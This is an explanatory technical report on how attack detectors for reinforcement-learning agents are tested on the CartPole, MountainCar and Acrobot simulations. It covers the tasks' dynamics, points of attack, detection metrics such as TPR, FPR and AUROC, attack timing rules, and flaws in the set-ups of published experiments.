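# Testing attack detectors for reinforcement learning on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot

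## What are the three tasks, and what does an attack detector do in them?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Researchers have trained agents this way to play Go and video games, steer simulated cars and control robots. Someone who can tamper with an agent's sensor readings, commands or training can make it fail. An attack detector is a program that runs alongside the agent and raises an alarm when the data reaching the agent look wrong.

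Researchers often test attack detectors on CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, three small physics simulations from a family called classic control. In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to climb out of a valley, and in Acrobot, a two-link arm has to swing its free end up high. Two to six numbers describe the full state of each task at any moment.

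### One episode of CartPole

In the general setting described by *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016), the agent takes an action at each step, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An episode is one run of the task, from a random starting state until the run ends.

CartPole has four state variables: the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, the reference page for the current version, the simulator draws all four at random between −0.05 and 0.05 at the start of each episode. Suppose it draws a position of 0.02 metres, a velocity of −0.01, an angle of 0.03 radians (a lean of about 1.7 degrees to the right) and an angular velocity of 0.04. The agent can push the cart left or right, always with the same force. If it pushes right, the four values one fiftieth of a simulated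 second later are 0.0198, 0.185, 0.0308 and −0.243. The cart is now moving right, and the pole has begun to rotate back towards the vertical. The agent receives a reward of 1.

That is one *transition*, which consists of a state, an action, the next state and a reward. The simulator computes two accelerations from the push, gravity and the masses of the cart and pole. It then adds 0.02 times the old velocities to the position and angle, and 0.02 times the accelerations to the velocities. This is why the velocities jumped in the example while the position and angle hardly changed. After the random start, the simulator adds no noise.

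The *observation* is the set of numbers that the agent receives. In an untampered CartPole, it is identical to the state. The distinction matters because an attacker may change the numbers on their way to the agent without changing the state of the simulated cart and pole.

A CartPole episode ends in failure when the pole leans more than 12 degrees or the centre of the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the middle of the track. Otherwise it stops after 500 steps, or ten simulated seconds. Every step earns a reward of 1, so a perfect episode scores 500. The observation format allows positions up to 4.8 and angles up to 24 degrees, twice the failure limits. A reported position of 3 in the middle of an episode therefore fits the format but cannot be genuine, because the episode would have ended when the cart passed 2.4.

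The agent's rule for choosing an action is its *policy*. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and for tasks with a few discrete actions the usual way to train one is the deep Q-network, or DQN, which Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, credit to Mnih and colleagues in 2013. A DQN estimates a *Q-value* for each action: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards, with later rewards counting for less. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write this as an expected discounted sum, which comes to

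Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where s is the state, a the action, r₀, r₁ and so on the rewards, and γ a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never drops the pole has Q-values near 100, because 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … adds up to 100.

For CartPole, the network takes in four numbers and outputs two Q-values, and the agent pushes the cart in the direction with the higher one. During training it sometimes pushes in a random direction instead, to explore. The learning program stores transitions in a memory called a replay buffer, draws batches from it, and adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between Q(s, a) and a target. The target is the reward received plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, or the reward alone if the next state is terminal.

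Much of the security problem arises because the agent chooses between left and right by comparing their Q-values. When these are close, a small change in the observation can reverse their order and make the agent push the wrong way.

### MountainCar and Acrobot

The table describes the current versions of all three tasks. The Farama Foundation's *Mountain Car* and *Acrobot* pages are the sources for those two tasks.

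| | CartPole-v1 | MountainCar-v0 | Acrobot-v1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep the pole upright | Reach the flag on the right-hand hill | Swing the free end above a set height |
| Observation | Cart position (±4.8), cart velocity (unbounded), pole angle (±0.418 rad), pole angular velocity (unbounded) | Position (−1.2 to 0.6), velocity (±0.07) | Cosine and sine of two joint angles (each ±1), two angular velocities (±4π and ±9π rad/s) |
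| Actions | Push left, push right | Accelerate left, do nothing, accelerate right | Torque of −1, 0 or +1 at the middle joint |
| Reward | +1 per step | −1 per step | −1 per step, 0 on reaching the goal |
| Start | All four values between −0.05 and 0.05 | Position between −0.6 and −0.4, velocity 0 | Both angles and both angular velocities between −0.1 and 0.1 |
| Terminates when | Angle beyond ±12° or position beyond ±2.4 | Position reaches 0.5 | Free end passes the target height |
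| Step limit | 500 | 200 | 500 |

MountainCar is the simplest of the three, and two lines of arithmetic define its motion. Write x for position, v for velocity and a for the action, coded 0 for left, 1 for no acceleration and 2 for right:

vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + 0.001(aₜ − 1) − 0.0025 cos(3xₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + vₜ₊₁

The simulator then clips the position and velocity to their ranges and sets the velocity to zero if the car hits a wall. If a car at rest at x = −0.5 accelerates right, its velocity becomes 0.001 − 0.0025 × 0.0707, or about 0.00082, and it moves to x = −0.49918.

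These constants make the task difficult. The engine contributes at most 0.001 per step and the slope up to 0.0025, so gravity is stronger than the engine between roughly x = −0.39 and x = 0.39. Sutton explained in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (1996) that the car must first move away from the goal, backing up the left-hand slope to gain momentum from the descent. An untrained agent finds this hard to discover because every action earns −1 until it first reaches the goal, and Towers and colleagues note that the task often needs a deliberate exploration mechanism. This is a practical problem for detection experiments, because an attack cannot lower the score of an agent that already scores −200, the minimum.

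Acrobot is a chain of two links that hangs from a fixed pivot, with torque applied only at the joint between the links. Sutton compares it to a gymnast on a high bar who can swing only by bending at the waist. The acceleration of each joint depends on both angles, both angular velocities and the torque, so the equations are much longer than MountainCar's, but just as exact. The target condition is −cos θ₁ − cos(θ₁ + θ₂) > 1, where θ₁ is the angle of the upper link from straight down and θ₂ is the angle of the lower link relative to the upper one. The left-hand side is the height of the free end above the pivot in link lengths, so the free end must rise more than one link length above the pivot. This height ranges from −2 when the arm hangs straight down to +2 when it points straight up.

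In Sutton's experiments, the agent chose a torque five times a second. Dann's version of the code keeps that rate and sets the torque noise to zero, so Acrobot, like CartPole and MountainCar, is deterministic once the starting state is known.

Towers and colleagues distinguish *termination*, where the state itself ends the episode, from *truncation*, where time runs out. Termination is failure and truncation is success in CartPole, and the reverse holds in MountainCar and Acrobot. A successful attack therefore tends to shorten CartPole episodes and lengthen episodes of the other two tasks, so any comparison of alarms per episode between attacked and clean episodes has to account for episode length.

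### Where the tasks came from

All three tasks were created for purposes other than security testing. CartPole goes back to *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983), which showed that a system of two simple adaptive elements could learn to balance a pole on a movable cart. The current version rewards the learner for each step it survives, but the original gave only a failure signal when the pole fell too far or the cart hit the end of the track (Barto, Sutton and Watkins, *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*). The aim was for the system to learn from delayed consequences.

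The Farama Foundation traces MountainCar to Moore's 1990 Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Efficient memory-based learning for robot control*, about robots that predict the effect of an action by recalling their closest past experience. Sutton used MountainCar in 1996 and added the acrobot, a larger and harder problem that control engineers had already studied. His printed equations for the acrobot lacked some terms, but he has since confirmed that his experiments used the correct equations, which are the default today.

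*A Brief Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists CartPole and MountainCar among the early standard benchmarks for new algorithms. They became ubiquitous through Gym, a library that OpenAI released in 2016 to give many tasks a common interface. Its first release included the classic control tasks. The Farama Foundation maintains Gym's successor, Gymnasium, whose classic control suite has a fourth member, Pendulum.

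Gym also introduced version numbers because results from before and after a change to an environment are not comparable, and this includes detection results. CartPole-v0 capped episodes at 200 steps, while v1 caps them at 500. Acrobot-v0 reported the two joint angles directly, while v1 reports the sine and cosine of each, so a detector fitted to one version would not accept observations from the other.

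### Where an attacker can act

*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists five targets for attacks on these agents: the environment, observations, rewards, actions and policies. For classic control, it is easier to think of four points where an attack can enter: the observation, the action, the reward and the training process.

An attack on the *observation* changes the numbers that the simulator sends to the agent. If the true pole angle is 0.03 radians and the attacker adds a perturbation δ of −0.06, the agent receives −0.03, so the pole appears to lean left when it leans right. The attacker usually has to keep δ within some limit, and may alter every reading or only a few chosen ones. Schott and colleagues stress that such an attack leaves the true state untouched. It affects the episode only if it changes the agent's next action.

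In an attack on the *action*, the attacker changes what the agent chose, for example by delivering a push to the left when the agent chose a push to the right. The next observation is genuine but doesn't match the agent's chosen action, so a detector that compares the two can in principle notice the attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a method by Lee and colleagues that spreads its changes over several actions and time steps, and reduced the agent's total reward more than the other method they tried.

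The *reward* matters only while the agent is learning, because a trained policy no longer uses it. An attacker who controls the reward can teach the agent a different task. For example, if MountainCar's reward were 0 instead of −1 whenever the car sat on the valley floor, the agent would learn to stay there. Such crude tampering is easy to spot in these three tasks because the genuine reward takes only one or two values. It is far harder to spot in tasks where the reward varies from step to step.

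Attacks on *training* can change the stored transitions, the environment or the network itself. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) sorts such "poisoning" by what the attacker corrupts (rewards, actions before the environment applies them, or the transition dynamics), and *Angel or Demon* (2026) describes the common aim as steering the agent's updates towards a goal the attacker has set in advance. A backdoor is a training attack that makes the policy behave normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears, and then do what the attacker wants. A detector that checks the agent's behaviour therefore has nothing abnormal to find before the trigger appears. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) traces the idea to TrojDRL, an attack that inserted triggered samples into the training data and modified their rewards.

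### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector turns the incoming data into an *anomaly score*, one number for each step or episode. A higher score means the data look less normal. When the score passes a *threshold*, the detector raises an alarm.

In MountainCar, the score can be as simple as the gap between the car's reported position and the position the simulator's equations predict, called the *residual*. A car at rest at −0.5 and accelerating right must next appear at −0.49918, so a reported position of −0.48918 gives a residual of 0.01. On a clean step, the residual is zero apart from rounding. Outside a simulator, a detector would not have exact equations and would need to learn from examples what normal transitions look like. Its residuals would never be quite zero, so choosing the threshold would require judgment.

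It is less clear what the agent should do after an alarm. Schott and colleagues describe the purpose of detection as finding and skipping altered observations, and say this suits settings where the agent need not act on every observation. The classic control tasks are not such settings, because the simulator advances only when it receives an action. In MountainCar and Acrobot, the agent could choose an action that does nothing. CartPole has no such action, so an experimenter who discards a suspicious reading must still decide which way to push.

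To judge a detector, the experimenter runs it on steps whose true status is known and compares alarms with facts. Take ten steps of an episode in which an attacker alters the observations at steps 5 to 8. The scores here are invented:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
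| Score | 2 | 1 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

With the threshold at 6.5, the detector raises an alarm at steps 3, 6, 7 and 8. It catches three of the four attacked steps, so the *true positive rate* (TPR) is 3/4, or 0.75. It also raises an alarm on one of the six clean steps, so the *false positive rate* (FPR) is 1/6, or about 0.17. The attack begins at step 5 and the first alarm after that comes at step 6, so the *detection delay* is one step.

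Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. At 8.5, the detector raises no false alarms but misses half of the attacked steps. At 4.5, it catches all four without delay but raises two false alarms. The *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis for every possible threshold. For these ten steps, it passes through the points (0, 0.5), (0.17, 0.75) and (0.33, 1). A perfect detector's curve would go straight up the left-hand edge and then along the top, while random scores would give a curve close to the diagonal.

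The area under this curve, the *AUROC*, is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked step scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, four attacked and six clean steps make 24 pairs. Attacked steps 6 and 7 each score higher than all six clean steps, step 8 scores higher than every clean step except step 3, and step 5 scores higher than four of them. The attacked step therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. This figure averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

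All these rates can also be calculated per episode. The ten steps above then count as a single attacked episode, and any alarm in it is a success, even if the only one is the mistaken alarm at step 3. An FPR of 1 percent per step means about five false alarms in a clean 500-step CartPole episode, while an FPR of 1 percent per episode means a false alarm in one of every hundred clean episodes.

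## Why do security researchers test on tasks this small?

The most obvious reason is that small tasks take less computing time. Results in reinforcement learning vary a lot from one training run to the next, so a convincing experiment needs many runs, and each run takes a long time on larger benchmarks. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) calculated the computing time needed to evaluate Rainbow, an agent that adds six improvements to DQN. Its designers tested it on 57 Atari games. Training on one game takes about five days on a specialised graphics processor, and researchers normally want at least five runs per game, which comes to 1,425 days. On CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot, the same kind of agent finishes training on an ordinary processor in under two hours.

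Running the simulators without any learning takes very little computing time. In *Analyzing Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks with Random Weight Guessing*, Oller, Glasmachers and Cuccu (2020) ran 200,000 episodes of CartPole in about three minutes on one 32-core machine. The same number took 50 minutes in MountainCar and four hours in Acrobot.

Security researchers tend to use the compute they save on small tasks to test more cases. *Angel or Demon* reports 14,664 backdoor cases across nine environments, including CartPole, MountainCar and Acrobot. In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) created 90 altered versions of CartPole by giving each of five physical constants, such as gravity and pole length, 18 new values between a tenth of the default and ten times the default.

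Repetition matters as much as coverage and is easier to neglect. If a detector raises a false alarm in 2 of 200 clean episodes, its estimated false positive rate is 1 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 3.6 percent. With 100 false alarms in 10,000 episodes, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 0.8 and 1.2 percent. Obando-Ceron and Castro got wide, inconclusive intervals from ten runs per agent on the small tasks, and clear ones from 100 runs. The repeats also need to include newly trained agents, because two DQNs trained on the same task can behave differently.

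### Exact labels and readable plots

In any simulator, experimenters who inject an attack know exactly which steps it affected, which they need to know to calculate a detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). This is a reason to test in simulation, but it doesn't explain why researchers choose CartPole over simulated tasks that need more compute.

The labels are also limited because they record only whether a step was attacked, not whether the attack did any harm. In *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning*, Majadas, García and Fernández (2024) tested a detector on all three tasks and noted that some of their perturbations hardly changed the agent's path. Those steps are still labelled as attacked, so failing to raise an alarm on them counts as a miss.

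Small tasks have an advantage over larger simulators because they have few variables. MountainCar has only two, position and velocity, so its entire state can be plotted on a two-axis graph. A successful episode traces a widening spiral as the car rocks back and forth and gains speed, and a falsified observation may appear as a dot away from the line. If the experimenter also colours each point on the graph by the action the policy would choose there, the colours show the borders between "accelerate left" and "accelerate right", where the agent is easiest to mislead.

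This advantage shrinks in CartPole, which has four variables, and Acrobot, whose observations have six, because a flat plot can't show them all. A detector that examines whole transitions must handle even more numbers, since the state, action, next state and reward add up to 6 numbers in MountainCar, 10 in CartPole and 14 in Acrobot. Majadas and colleagues reduce each transition to a single distance from normal data and follow that distance over time, instead of plotting the transitions directly.

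### Do small tasks give the right answers?

Experiments that take little compute are useful only if their results don't mislead. Obando-Ceron and Castro tested this for learning algorithms by asking whether Rainbow's designers would have reached the same conclusions on small tasks. They used CartPole, MountainCar, Acrobot and LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. They added each of Rainbow's components to a plain DQN, then removed each one from the full Rainbow, and averaged 100 runs per variant. They also ran fewer experiments on MinAtar, a set of five miniature Atari games.

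An agent with all the components was still the best overall choice on the small tasks, but some of the detailed results differed. Distributional reinforcement learning, one of the components, makes the network predict the whole spread of possible future rewards instead of the average. In contrast to the original Atari findings, adding it alone to a DQN could hurt performance on Acrobot, and removing it from Rainbow could help on MountainCar. Munchausen reinforcement learning, a later technique that had produced a record-setting Atari agent, brought little improvement on the small tasks.

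Obando-Ceron and Castro's most persuasive result was a side discovery on small tasks that led to an improvement on larger games. The original DQN learned with the Huber loss, a variant of squared error that gives less weight to large errors. Plain squared error worked much better on all the small tasks and miniature games. They then tested it with a newer optimiser on 60 full Atari games, and the two together overwhelmingly beat the original loss and optimiser.

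This is a good case for small tasks, but a limited one. The authors knew the Rainbow result before they started, and they concede that revisiting a finding is much easier than discovering it. They explicitly do not ask researchers to put less emphasis on large benchmarks. They also compared learning algorithms, not detectors. An equivalent study for detectors would rank several of them on the three tasks and on a much larger one, then compare the rankings.

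Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, has since extended the argument to Atari, which many researchers now regard as exhausted. In his view, a benchmark on which agents already score very well can still help researchers understand how a method works. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) attributes much of the field's progress to increasingly complex environments. The two views are compatible, since CartPole may help researchers find out why a detector misses a certain kind of attack without providing good evidence that the detector would protect a robot.

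### Solving CartPole by guessing

Oller and colleagues made the case against these tasks without training any networks. They generated 10,000 neural networks with random weights for each of three small designs and ran each network for 20 episodes. In CartPole, the simplest design has eight weights. It multiplies each of the four readings by one weight for "left" and another for "right", adds up the results for each direction, and pushes in the direction with the larger total. Only the difference between the totals matters, so four numbers are enough to define the policy.

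Over 3 percent of these networks solved CartPole, which means averaging more than 195 out of 200. At that rate, random guessing takes about 33 attempts on average and has a 95 percent chance of succeeding within 100. Oller and colleagues concluded that the task is trivial and probably unsuitable for testing sophisticated learning algorithms. They used the older, 200-step version. A smaller share of networks would probably solve the 500-step version, which gives the cart more time to drift off the track.

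The other two tasks held out better. The table gives the results for the design that produced the best single network on each task.

| Task | "Solved" score used by Oller and colleagues | Best random network | Score reached by the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole-v0 | 195 | 200 | 200 |
| MountainCar-v0 | −110 | −120.2 | −144.2 |
| Acrobot-v1 | −60 | −72.8 | −79.9 |

Whether random networks can solve Acrobot depends on the definition of "solved". Oller and colleagues derived their target of −60 from public leaderboards, but the Farama Foundation sets the threshold at −100. At least one random network in a thousand comfortably beats that threshold. Random networks do fail on MountainCar. Most never reached the flag, and when Oller and colleagues gave the networks bias terms (constants added to each neuron's input), at least 99.9 percent of them scored the minimum of −200.

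Another reason to use the three tasks together is that they pose different problems. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole that a few wrong pushes can bring down. A good agent keeps all four readings close to zero, so its clean data fill only a small region. In MountainCar, the agent has to build momentum, and a wrong action usually delays it instead of ending the episode. The clean data stretch from one side of the valley to the other. In Acrobot, the agent swings up two linked parts with large, fast movements. A detector that works on one of these patterns may struggle with another. Majadas and colleagues had the most difficulty with MountainCar, which they attributed to the task having only two variables and to attacked transitions differing little from normal ones.

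All three tasks have only a few variables, exact equations and no sensor noise, so a detector's success on all three is weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

A task with a trivial control policy does not necessarily make attacks easy to detect. A detector has to distinguish attacked steps from clean ones, and the difficulty of that depends on the perturbation and on how regular the clean data are, not on how many weights a controller needs. Majadas and colleagues' detector did at least as well on Acrobot as on CartPole against every attack they tried, although CartPole is much easier to control. The comparison is rough because they used different perturbation sizes on the two tasks.

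How easy these tasks are matters more when the threat is a poisoned policy, because a defender who distrusted a CartPole network could replace it with a simple rule that uses four hand-picked numbers. Such an experiment is interesting only as a stand-in for tasks where nobody knows a simple rule.

Random guessing could also help people who build detectors. At a success rate of 3 percent, 10,000 guesses yield about 300 working CartPole policies in a few minutes. An experimenter could fit a detector to one of them and count the false alarms it raises on the others. A one-line rule, such as an alarm whenever a reading jumps further than it ever did in clean data, could similarly serve as a baseline for detectors. If it catches as many attacks as an elaborate method at the same false positive rate, the test was too easy to show that the elaborate method is better.

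### One name, several tests

The remaining argument is that shared environments make results comparable. Anyone can load CartPole and check a rival's numbers, at least in principle.

Majadas and colleagues describe their settings as the predefined ones in Gym, but they list a maximum of 300 steps for a CartPole episode, while Gym's limit is 200 in v0 and 500 in v1. Their limits of 200 steps for MountainCar and 500 for Acrobot match standard versions. The 300 may be a cap in their own code or a mistake in the table. Either way, a reader who loads CartPole from Gym will get a different test.

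The step limit affects detection results even if nothing else changes. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.1 percent per step and its false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a full-length clean episode is 18 percent with 200 steps, 26 percent with 300 and 39 percent with 500. Judged by the share of clean episodes with a false alarm, the same detector would look about twice as bad on v1 as on v0.

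The table also gives the range of the pole angle as −41.8 to 41.8, but the current documentation gives ±0.418 radians, or 24 degrees. The likely source is the Gym wiki's *CartPole v0* page, which lists ±41.8 degrees and says that the episode ends at 20.9 degrees instead of 12. Twelve degrees is 0.209 radians, so somebody apparently moved the decimal point and labeled the result as degrees. The error probably had no effect on the experiment, but it shows how easily a wrong specification on a reference page can end up in a published paper.

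The library also has options that change an environment's behaviour without changing its name or version number, so version numbers don't fully prevent such confusion. One line of code switches Acrobot-v1 to the equations with the missing terms. A setting in CartPole-v1 changes the reward from 1 per step to 0 per step and −1 at the end. Users can also widen the range of starting states in all three tasks. Any detector that uses the reward in its calculations, such as Majadas and colleagues', would receive different data with the alternative reward even if the cart and pole moved identically.

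Nobody in these studies measured how much such differences affect detectors, but there is evidence that they affect learning algorithms. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) compared two widely used versions of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The versions differ in the number of joints, the reward, and whether a fall ends the episode. Each algorithm was run 30 times. On the first version, two algorithms matched or beat a popular third one. On the second, those two earned no reward at all, while the third still made some progress. When falls no longer ended the episode on the first version, only one of the two did worse, so that difference cannot explain the whole gap. Hopper's two versions differ more than CartPole-v0 and v1 do, so these results don't show how large the effect would be on CartPole.

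Hidden defaults can cause similar problems. Castro points out that two popular software libraries end an Atari episode when the player loses a life, while two others do not, and that this choice alone can greatly affect an agent's measured performance.

Gym standardises only part of a detection experiment: the cart, the pole and the rules. It does not supply the attack, the trained agent or the clean data used to fit the detector, so two research groups can both use CartPole-v1 and still differ on all three. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro made a related complaint in 2021, when they found that earlier researchers had built their own test environments because there was no common benchmark for unfamiliar inputs. Sharing an environment makes it possible to compare published detectors, but researchers don't always do so. Majadas and colleagues compared their method with a simpler variant in a small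 maze, but did not run any rival published detector on the three control tasks.

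## How are attacks on the agent's readings simulated and labelled?

Experimenters usually train the agent first, then freeze its policy, run it in the simulator and add a perturbation δ to some observations, so the policy receives s + δ instead of s. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, used this set-up on four Atari games and found that tiny changes to the screen image sharply lowered trained agents' scores. Freezing the policy suits detection experiments because an agent that is still learning changes its behaviour even without an attack.

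Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the attacked observation as

s̄ₜ = sₜ + bₜδₜ

where bₜ is 1 if the attacker alters the reading at step t and 0 otherwise. The attacker has to decide what to add (δₜ) and when to add it (bₜ). An experimenter can store bₜ as the label for each reading, which looks like a complete solution to the labelling problem but isn't one.

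### What the attacker adds

Huang and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, a technique from image recognition. It uses the network's weights to work out whether raising or lowering each input would reduce the network's rating of the agent's preferred action, then moves every input by the same amount ε in the harmful direction. With pixel brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.001 often cut the agent's score by half or more. Perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered the score, though usually by less.

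*Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (Kos and Song, 2017) compared crafted perturbations with random noise in Pong. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel hardly affected the agent, but much smaller crafted perturbations succeeded.

A rough calculation suggests that this gap is far smaller on classic control tasks. Suppose the agent's preference for one action is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of equal size w. A crafted perturbation that changes each input by ε shifts the sum by nεw, because every change shifts it in the same direction. Random changes of +ε or −ε partly cancel, so the typical shift is only √n × εw. The crafted shift is therefore √n times as large, a ratio of 42 for the 42-by-42-pixel images that Kos and Song used, 2 for CartPole and about 1.4 for MountainCar.

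Majadas and colleagues defined six preset perturbations, some minor and some more damaging. Only their learned attack picks the perturbation that does the most harm for its cost. The other attacks pick one of the six at random, so their names describe only their timing. For example, Lin and colleagues' original attack computed a perturbation that would make the agent take its least preferred action, while the version in the detection experiment adds a random preset at similar moments.

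By the calculation above, random noise substitutes for crafted noise better on these tasks than on Atari. It is still a weaker attack, because about half the time it pushes the agent towards the action it already preferred. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul and Marchal, 2021) excludes random noise from its attacks because a defender can easily detect it.

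### When the attacker strikes

The simplest timing rule is to attack at every step, as Huang and colleagues did. Later papers call this the uniform attack, but some use the term differently. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation* (Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues, 2022) tested a uniform attack that did not run continually, to bring it closer to real conditions. Majadas and Fernández worked on both that paper and the 2024 detector.

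Lin and colleagues argued that altering every reading makes an attack easier to detect and wastes effort on moments when the agent's choice hardly matters. In Pong, for example, the paddle's movement makes little difference while the ball is far away. Their attacker alters readings only when the agent strongly prefers one action, measured by the gap between the probabilities of its most and least preferred actions. A DQN produces Q-values instead of probabilities, so the attacker converts the Q-values with a softmax function, which has an adjustable temperature. On five Atari games, this method lowered the reward as much as attacking every step did, with a quarter as many attacks.

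Kos and Song attacked when the estimated value of the current state, meaning the total future reward the agent expects from it, was above 1.4. They reasoned that the agent was then about to score. In one comparison, this altered about 120 frames per episode and was much more effective than altering every tenth frame regardless of the value, which altered about 125.

The attacker in the fourth approach learns when to attack. In *Learning adversarial attack policies through multi-objective reinforcement learning*, García, Majadas and Fernández (2020) trained an attacker to reduce the victim's performance as much as possible while keeping the cost of its attacks low. Because these aims conflict, the researchers mapped the best available trade-offs on four tasks, including CartPole and MountainCar. Majadas and colleagues later tested their detector against two versions of this attacker, one weighted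 towards damage and one towards low cost.

The two 2017 rules do not transfer well from Atari to classic control. In the value-based attack, Majadas and colleagues attack when the highest Q-value exceeds 1.4, the threshold Kos and Song chose for Pong. In CartPole, the agent earns 1 per step, so with their discount factor of 0.99 the Q-value is already about 1.99 two steps before the pole falls, and the rule would trigger an attack at almost every step. In MountainCar, every step gives a reward of −1, so no correct Q-value can be above −1. In Acrobot, none can be above 0, so the rule as printed would never trigger an attack on either task. Majadas and colleagues nevertheless report results for it on both, so either their code rescales something or their networks' estimates are far from the true values. The paper does not mention any rescaling.

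The reasoning behind the rule doesn't apply to CartPole either. The agent earns the same reward at every step, so it is never "about to score". The value is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is near the centre, which is when a single wrong push does the least harm.

The preference-based rule has a similar problem because Majadas and colleagues set its threshold at 0.3 without giving the softmax temperature. With two actions, a probability gap of 0.3 corresponds to a Q-value gap of about 0.62 at a temperature of 1 and 6.2 at a temperature of 10. Villanueva and colleagues compared the Q-values directly instead of converting them to probabilities. These choices determine which steps the attacker alters, and so which steps count as attacked in scoring the detector.

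Attack research has since moved away from such rules. Russo and Proutiere (2019) criticised the earlier attacks as heuristics and treated the attack as an optimisation problem, with MountainCar and CartPole among their test tasks. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a wider shift from minimising the number of attacks to maximising the damage. A recent example appears in *CIVA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn a model of their surroundings from images. It describes PA-AD, an attacker that learns by reinforcement learning to minimise the victim's total reward:

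maximise E[−Σ rₜ], with no input changed by more than ε

The formula has no penalty for frequent attacks, so the attacker can alter every reading slightly. Tests that use only occasional, larger jumps don't cover this kind of attack.

### How large is "small" noise?

A single limit ε makes sense for images because all pixels share the same scale, but the readings in classic control have different scales. The table compares the width of each reading's range with the largest perturbations that Majadas and colleagues list. For CartPole, it uses the range between the failure limits.

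| Task | Reading | Largest listed perturbation | Width of range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Position | 0.025 | 1.8 | 1.4% |
| MountainCar | Velocity | 0.025 | 0.14 | 18% |
| CartPole | Cart position | 0.45 | 4.8 | 9% |
| CartPole | Pole angle | 0.43 (units not stated) | 0.419 rad | 103% if in radians |
| Acrobot | Sines and cosines | 0.025 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Acrobot | First angular velocity | 0.31 | 25.1 | 1.2% |
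| Acrobot | Second angular velocity | 0.71 | 56.5 | 1.3% |

In Acrobot, the perturbations are almost exactly proportional to the ranges of the readings. In MountainCar, the same perturbation of 0.025 applies to both readings, although the velocity range is about thirteen times narrower. According to the update rule in the Farama Foundation's documentation, the engine and slope together can change the car's velocity by at most 0.0035 in one step. The velocity perturbation is seven times that, even though it may look small next to the numbers in the other tasks.

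The −0.43 listed for the CartPole angle is harder to interpret. Gym gives the angle in radians, and an episode ends at about 0.21 radians in either direction. If the −0.43 is also in radians, adding it to any angle that occurs during an episode gives a reading past the failure limit, and a simple range check would catch it every time. If it is in degrees, it shifts the reading by only 0.0075 radians, less than 2 percent of the range, and might be hard to notice.

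The noise is more likely to be in radians, because the attack adds it to Gym's own output. But the paper's angle range appears to repeat the Gym wiki's mistake about degrees, so the noise may be in degrees too. (OpenAI's edit history shows that someone later changed the wiki's angle limits to match the code.) Only the paper's code could confirm the unit. Until someone checks it, the CartPole attacks on the angle could be either very obvious or very subtle.

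The listed values are the extremes for six presets, so a typical perturbation may be much smaller. CartPole's velocities have no limits, so their perturbations can't be given as a percentage of a range, but they can be compared with the change in a normal step. In the CartPole example at the start of this report, one push changed the cart's velocity by about 0.2 and the pole's angular velocity by about 0.28. The largest listed perturbations are 0.50 for the cart's velocity and 0.81 for the pole's angular velocity, between two and three times as large as those changes.

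### One false reading, two strange transitions

The label bₜ applies to a reading, but many detectors score transitions. Each reading in the middle of an episode is part of two transitions, as the next state of one and the starting state of the following one.

Altering one number in one reading can produce two impossible transitions. For example, if the car in MountainCar starts at rest at −0.5 and keeps accelerating right, its next two true positions are −0.49918 and −0.49754. If the attacker adds 0.01 to the first of these, the agent receives −0.48918. In the transition into the false reading, the car appears to move 0.0108 to the right instead of 0.0008. In the transition out of it, the car appears to move 0.0084 to the left while accelerating right with a positive velocity.

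Villanueva and colleagues define the detector's job as deciding whether the *next* state in a transition is false, so the first transition counts as attacked and the second as clean. An alarm on the second is therefore a false positive, even though that transition contains a false number.

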